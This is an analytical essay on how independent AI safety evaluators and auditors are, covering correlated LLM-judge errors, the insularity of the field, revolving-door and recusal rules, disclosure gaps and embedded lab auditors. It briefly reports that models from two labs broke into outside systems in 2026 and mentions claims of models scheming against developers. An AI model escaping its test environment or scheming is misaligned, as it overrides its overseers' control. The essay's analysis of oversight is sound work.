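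*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Errors were almost as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

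Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were roughly twice as independent as panels of models. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it is a poor guide to colleagues who have spent years together. Some of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with the majority was not always unreasonable.

More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%.

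But the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 93.3% on the same questions without any help. On a second set, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best. Variety is therefore worth having, but not if it means giving up too much skill.

These results are about software, and people differ from it in many ways. For example, people can ask each other questions and change their minds. The results still show that having different employers is weak evidence that two judgements are independent. The results may also matter directly to evaluators, because a lab and an institute that both use leading AI models to grade test answers could make the same errors even if their staff had never met.

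### Groupthink and its weak evidence

Groupthink is the most popular explanation for why capable people agree on something foolish. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement so much that they suppress their doubts. He used cases from American foreign policy, such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and contrasted them with successes such as the Marshall Plan. According to *The Psychologist*, the defects Janis saw in such groups included considering few options, ignoring new information about the risks of their choice, making little use of experts and having no plan for failure.

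Groupthink theory is well known but has not been tested much. Janis relied on case studies, which are weak evidence because a researcher who starts from a disaster can usually find a meeting where someone kept quiet. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, fewer than two dozen studies examined the phenomenon itself between 1972 and 1998. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, reports that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical analyses and laboratory tests and was more favorable, but mainly praised the theory for stimulating research. The introduction to a collection of papers from the same period, *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, notes that the contributors reached the full range of opinions from the same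 evidence.

The word "groupthink" does not explain much about AI safety until someone shows that people had doubts and kept them to themselves. Irving's view that groupthink had narrowed safety work inside companies is useful testimony, but it is one person's recollection of what several workplaces felt like.

A group can also agree on a mistake without any pressure to conform. Zollman's survey describes a game in which people take turns to draw three marbles from a bag in private and announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The first three players all announce red, and the fourth then draws two blue marbles and one red. The first player must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out the fourth player's evidence. The other two announcements make red slightly more likely, so she says red too. Everyone after her reasons the same way, even if their combined draws point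 to blue.

Players in the game can go wrong without being timid or biased, because they hear each other's verdicts but don't see the marbles. Experiments with real players have mostly confirmed that groups waste information in this way, although some players stick with their own draw, which helps those who come later. AI evaluators could make the same mistake if they publish short verdicts one after another. A third evaluator with mildly worrying results might sensibly discount them after two respected teams had found nothing. If those teams published their evidence along with their verdicts, she could check whether they had looked in the same place.

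### Is AI safety one community?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and from the study of threats to human survival. The paper traces how the community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

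The paper's example of an imaginary student shows how this could produce a shared blind spot. She joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career on their advice and takes a job building language models. When she later meets an outside evaluator, they may both have read the same books at 20, though a record of job moves would show no connection between them.

The paper describes a culture and doesn't measure errors, so it can't show that the community is wrong about anything in particular. Ahmed and colleagues also use the term "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas, whose definition requires members to want the same kind of policy. Bengio, who tells people to leave the labs, and Christiano, who joined the board of one, evidently don't agree on strategy.

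Money is another shared influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Many programmes that train safety researchers depend on a small group of donors with similar views. Researchers who want grants have a reason to choose topics these donors already like, which may narrow the range of ideas the field pursues. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, so it had little to gain from this criticism.

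Friendship and romance also connect people, since much of the field lives in London or around San Francisco. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith. That is reassuring about favours, but people acting in good faith can still miss an assumption that all their friends share.

### The argument about METR's staff

In an online exchange about whether METR had used up scarce talent, Barnes wrote that only two or three of its current employees had worked in technical AI safety before joining. A critic recognised about half the names on the staff list and listed 14 people who had been involved in the field for years. They included a grant-maker, former research fellows and people who had studied at an AI safety centre in Berkeley.

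Barnes conceded that she had first overstated her claim and said she had meant full-time jobs in technical safety research. Several people on the list had come to METR straight from university or from policy work. By her count, the narrower claim was still about right.

Barnes's definition is reasonable for the question of talent, because someone who has never had a safety job isn't leaving one. The critic's broader count is more useful for shared mistakes, because a student can absorb a field's assumptions about which dangers matter from a summer fellowship, without holding a full-time post. Neither count shows that METR's staff share a particular error, and people who entered the field by different routes may well miss different things.

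Barnes also named, from memory, about 20 people at Anthropic who had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. She expected to be wrong about a couple of them. Even so, the list suggests that the labs' safety teams may share more background with each other than METR shares with any of them.

### The same dangers on every list

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover many of the same dangers, and evaluators concentrate on similar ones, such as biological misuse and loss of control.

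*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a broader set of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. None of the three frameworks lists addiction or self-harm as a risk area. The frameworks are for catastrophes, so the labs may deal with these problems under other policies. But an auditor who checked only whether a lab had followed its framework would not look for them.

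The paper's nearly 50 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, as well as academics, an AI insurance company and a firm that certifies consumer products. People from inside the field helped write a list that goes beyond the field's usual concerns, perhaps partly because they worked with outsiders. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

The overlap between the lists is weak evidence of error, because careful people who study the same technology should often reach the same conclusion. A real blind spot would be a danger missing from every list, so comparing the lists can't reveal it, but accidents sometimes can. In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. The labs may have shared a mistaken assumption about how well their test environments would contain an agent, or may just have built similar agents at about the same time.

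### What closeness is good for

Shared methods let people compare results. If one evaluator finds that model A completes 40% of its hacking tasks, and another finds that model B completes 60% of a different set, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. With a common set of tasks, the evaluators could tell, but any flaw in the set would mislead them both. They could run the common tasks first, then use their own methods to look for other problems.

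Close communities also work quickly, but fewer strangers check their work. In the *Testimonial Norms* model, scientists who talk mostly to specialists in their own field make discoveries sooner, but their results reach other people less accurately. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that one reason safety researchers gave for avoiding ordinary academic venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

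Another defence of the field is that its members argue constantly, which would be unlikely if they had stopped thinking. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to understand a model from its internal workings) "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Other researchers have warned that claims about models scheming against their developers come mostly from a "small set of overlapping authors" who may read too much into odd behaviour.

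Open disagreement doesn't guarantee independent errors, though. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items and were still equivalent to only about two independent judges. Safety researchers can argue fiercely about whether labs should pause while all assuming, for example, that a few weeks of testing will expose a dangerous model.

To measure shared mistakes directly, researchers could put 100 known flaws into a model and ask two evaluators with similar backgrounds to search for them separately. If each missed 20 and their misses were unrelated, they would have about four misses in common. If they had 12 in common, the evaluators might share a blind spot, or those 12 flaws might be hard for anyone to find. Giving the same model to a third team with a different background, such as bank-fraud investigators, would help show which explanation is right.

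## Rules for people who change sides

Legislators wrote most job-change rules to prevent favours and leaks. The rules do much less to address blind spots that people share because they trained in the same places. They can also exclude qualified people in a field as small as AI testing, where those with a conflict of interest are often the ones who know how to do the work.

### Waiting periods in government, banking and auditing

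US federal law mostly restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, not whom they may work for. A former official who worked on a specific matter, such as one company's contract, may never lobby the government about it on someone else's behalf. If she was responsible for the matter in her last year but didn't work on it herself, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency about anything for a year after they leave.

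If a tester at CAISI, the US institute, evaluates a lab's model and then leaves to join the lab, she could start the next day. She could never argue with CAISI about that evaluation on the lab's behalf, but she could advise the colleague who does. She could also help the lab do well on CAISI's next test, as long as she didn't reveal confidential information.

Officials seem to care about these limits. The one-year ban on senior officials applies above a certain salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that federal salaries cluster just below that threshold. Some officials apparently accept lower pay so that the ban won't limit their later jobs. This suggests that the ban makes former officials less valuable to employers, and that people can avoid it.

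A different federal rule covers people coming from industry. For a year after leaving a company, a new official normally needs permission to work on a matter in which that company is a party. A tester who left OpenAI for CAISI could therefore immediately work on another lab's models.

Bank examiners face a stricter rule. A senior examiner who led the supervision of a bank for at least two of her last 12 months in government may not take pay from that bank for a year after she leaves, even as a consultant. Congress passed the rule in 2004, after Senate investigators reported that the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank had gone to work there. Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide his money.

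The rule still lets the examiner join a rival bank, and there are thousands. In AI, the same rule could bar a lead evaluator from every frontier lab, including those that wanted her because she was strict. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators struggled to keep staff, and warned that tighter limits on leaving could make it harder to attract and keep good people.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act penalises the audit firm, rather than the auditor, when an auditor joins a client. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the year before the new audit begins. The company can still hire the auditor for one of these jobs, but it then has to find another audit firm. The rule doesn't cover a former auditor who takes a junior finance job and gets promoted a year later. Its effect is hard to judge because the main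 studies from before and after the law looked at people in different jobs.

A similar rule could backfire in AI. If a lab hired METR's lead evaluator to run its safety tests, METR would have to stop assessing that lab for a year, and few other organisations could take over. A lab could also use the rule to get rid of a strict evaluation organisation by making one of that organisation's staff a generous job offer.

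### What a two-year wait would cost

Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions between industry and auditing. The following figures are invented to show what that could cost. Suppose 20 people a year leave AI labs for auditing jobs, and a new rule makes each of them wait two years:

people waiting = 20 a year × 2 years = 40

For the first two years, no one would arrive from the labs. After that, 20 people would arrive each year as before, but what they knew about the labs' models would be two years old. If a quarter gave up waiting and found other work, only 15 a year would arrive. Somebody would also have to support those who waited, and paying 40 people £100,000 each would cost £4 million a year.

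A narrower rule would leave many more people available to assess each lab. If people only had to stay away from their own former lab, and the 40 came equally from four labs, 30 of them could assess any given lab. But a former OpenAI employee who assesses Anthropic may still hold OpenAI shares or want to see a rival do badly, so this rule works best when she has sold her shares.

Brundage and colleagues would also let auditing organisations subcontract work or form consortia when they lack expertise. A recent lab employee could then do a narrow task, such as explaining how a training method can distort test results, while other people decide what the results mean. The auditor would still have to check her explanation, because it could influence the people who judge the results.

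METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to compete with the labs for the same people, which is why an evaluator might resist a long wait between jobs.

### Recusal and the case of Matt Clifford

Recusal is less burdensome than a waiting period because the person can start work immediately. US law requires officials who are negotiating for a job to recuse themselves from any matter that would affect the possible employer's finances, and breaking this rule is a crime. Darleen Druyun, the Air Force official who went to Boeing, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break it. But the law doesn't cover an official who has only decided privately that she would like to work for a company one day.

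In Britain, recusal was not enough politically in a September 2026 case. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, and had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, a job that covers its dealings with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA but quit.

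Officials had known about Clifford's plan for a month, since 31 July, and had assessed it under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). The Code requires board members to declare interests that conflict with their duties or might seem to, and to stay out of decisions in which they have a financial interest. It doesn't forbid them to work for a company in a field their organisation funds. Britain's separate Business Appointment Rules let departments delay or restrict a former civil servant's new job, but they apply to people who leave, and Clifford planned to stay at ARIA.

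In August the department agreed two main safeguards. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and he would not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic announced his job on 2 September, which started a public argument. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, sent a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calling the two roles "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

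Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah said that questions remained after his resignation, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

McDonald let him stay as interim chair until 6 November under stricter terms. He now also had to recuse himself from decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. The department had thought weaker terms were enough when he was to stay indefinitely, yet it imposed these for only two months. It may have decided that the August terms were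 too weak, or it may only have been responding to criticism.

There is no public evidence that Clifford misused his position, and the original safeguards had little time to be tested. But recusal suited his job poorly. By Onwurah's account, much of the research ARIA funds is about AI or uses it, so he might have had to miss a good deal of the chair's work. A chair also influences an organisation through private conversations and by setting its general direction, and recusal is hard to apply to either. In reply, McDonald defended the new safeguards but named no conflict too serious for recusal.

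Recusal works better when the conflict covers a small and clearly defined part of someone's work. An evaluator who used to work at Google DeepMind can leave the evaluation of its models to colleagues if her organisation has enough staff. Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations, by contrast, took away the main part of his job at CAISI.

Partial recusal keeps more of a person's expertise than full recusal does. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that American heart associations let an expert with ties to a drug company discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former lab employee comment on a draft but not approve it, though colleagues who respect her may still follow her opinion.

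### Disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, but it works only if the questions cover the relevant ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, has a standard for independent evaluations that includes a checklist of conflicts. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the lab or a direct competitor while evaluating the lab. Bak-Coleman objects that someone who left the lab last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

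Two METR reports show the problem. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's checklist. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as evidence, so METR seems to have revealed the talks even though the checklist didn't ask about them. METR says its policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

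Credit rating analysts inflated their future employers' ratings during job talks like those. Disclosure lets readers be sceptical, but they can't tell how far to discount the conclusion. Recusal would have removed the problem, although it would have meant losing one evaluator's work.

Experiments also suggest that readers don't discount conflicted advice enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the volunteers corrected for only part of the exaggeration. The effect may be weaker among professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect, but disclosure still doesn't remove the conflict.

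Secrecy also limits how much disclosure helps. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the November assessment, and METR could tell readers about the redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers who learned about the job talks therefore couldn't check whether the talks had influenced METR's judgement.

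### Selling shares

Somebody who owns shares in a lab may lose money if she reports a serious flaw in its models. Requiring her to sell the shares completely removes this motive to keep quiet, which few other rules can do. US officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or broad funds, so the requirement need not cost them much.

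Shares in a private company are harder to sell, as Barnes found with her OpenAI equity. Her pledge to give most of it away reduced her financial interest without ending it. Apollo Research handles such cases by recusing anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. It also refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

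Money can also reach an evaluator through relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in a lab to his sister, a founder of the company, and then evaluates it. None of the specific questions in the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist would reveal this. Selling shares doesn't remove the hope of getting new ones, and an evaluator with no equity may want a lab job more than a colleague who made a fortune at a lab does.

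### Loans and term limits

A university can lend an expert to an institute, so that no lab is involved in the move. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked full-time at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In a talk given after he left, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), he explained that the institute had no budget of its own from Congress and ran on what he called "couch change" from the Commerce Department. He said one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford lent him.

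Federal officials normally can't take an outside salary for their government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which seems to have made Reich's loan possible, has an exception for people on loan from universities, other governments and some nonprofits, but not for company staff. Reich knew he would return to Stanford, so he had less reason to please a lab than someone who needed a new job.

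The drawback was that Reich, who was using his sabbatical, stayed only about nine months. He left because he wanted time for other projects and didn't know what would happen to the institute under the new administration. A university job also doesn't guarantee a different outlook. Reich had been on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when it created Open Philanthropy, later one of the main funders of AI safety, though he trained in philosophy rather than AI.

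A limit on total service, like the OPCW's seven years, forces every overseer to look for another job. Rotation avoids this. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner who leads a company's audit must hand it over after five years but can stay at the audit firm. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied a similar rule in China and found that auditors required more corrections to clients' accounts in the outgoing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The outgoing partners may have been more careful because a successor was about to read their files.

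An evaluator could rotate its lead assessor for each lab every year or two. It would lose some knowledge of how each lab works but keep the employee. Rotating less often may not prevent capture, since one New York Fed supervisor reported that it set in within three weeks.

### The rush for auditors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cited as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

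Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September. The signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

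There may not be enough auditors. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and equipment in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Teams of that size at all six companies would need 36 people, but METR's website lists only 25 technical staff. A strict two-year wait would begin excluding former lab employees just as companies were looking for auditors. With no wait, some people might audit labs they had worked for a few months earlier.

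Companies can also turn to general consultancies, which have many more staff. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the AI company, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

Nobody yet has the power to decide who counts as a qualified auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a lab can't shop around for a friendly auditor. Such an organisation would have to recruit many of its experienced staff from the same small group. It could itself be captured, or suffer leaks like those to KPMG.

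### Which rule addresses which risk

| Rule | Favours for a future employer | Loyalty to a past employer | Leaks | Shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before joining a lab | Makes them less rewarding | No effect | An overseer's secrets go out of date | No effect |
| Wait before auditing a lab | No effect | May let it fade | A lab's secrets go out of date | Little effect |
| Recusal | Works once job talks begin | Works if few companies are involved | Keeps new secrets from the person | No effect |
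| Disclosure | Warns readers | Warns readers | No effect | Helps only if it covers training and friendships |
| Sale of shares | No effect | Removes the financial motive | No effect | No effect |
| Loan from a university | Less temptation, since a job is waiting | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if the lender's outlook differs |
| Career term limit | May increase them | Prevents long familiarity | More people leave with secrets | Depends on who replaces them |

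Waiting periods seem most effective at preventing favours. Emery and Faccio found that former officials helped firms win government contracts only if they had left government within the past two years, so a two-year wait would remove most of that advantage. But a waiting period wouldn't have stopped the later leaks to KPMG, because Wada was still an inspector when he passed on the lists.

The last column is the weakest. After two years away from a lab, a tester has probably forgotten some of its secrets but not the way she learned to think about risk there, and her closest friends may still work at the lab. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

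Placing evaluators inside a lab may strengthen their ties to the people they assess. The New York Fed's supervisors, whom Beim's report described as deferential, also worked closely with the banks they supervised. The METR team at Anthropic can see far more than an outsider could, but its members will also socialize with the people they assess. Rotating the team would limit these ties, though each new member would need time to learn how the company works.

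Choosing evaluators with different backgrounds addresses shared outlook more directly. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked each lab to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Variety might also help politically. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. Such critics might take a warning more seriously if it came from somebody outside that movement.

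However, variety can conflict with financial independence. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but its staff are socially much closer to Anthropic's researchers than Accenture's consultants are, and probably share more of their assumptions. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and since December 2025 the two companies have had a partnership to sell Anthropic's models to businesses. The open letter would rule out an evaluator with other significant business with the lab.
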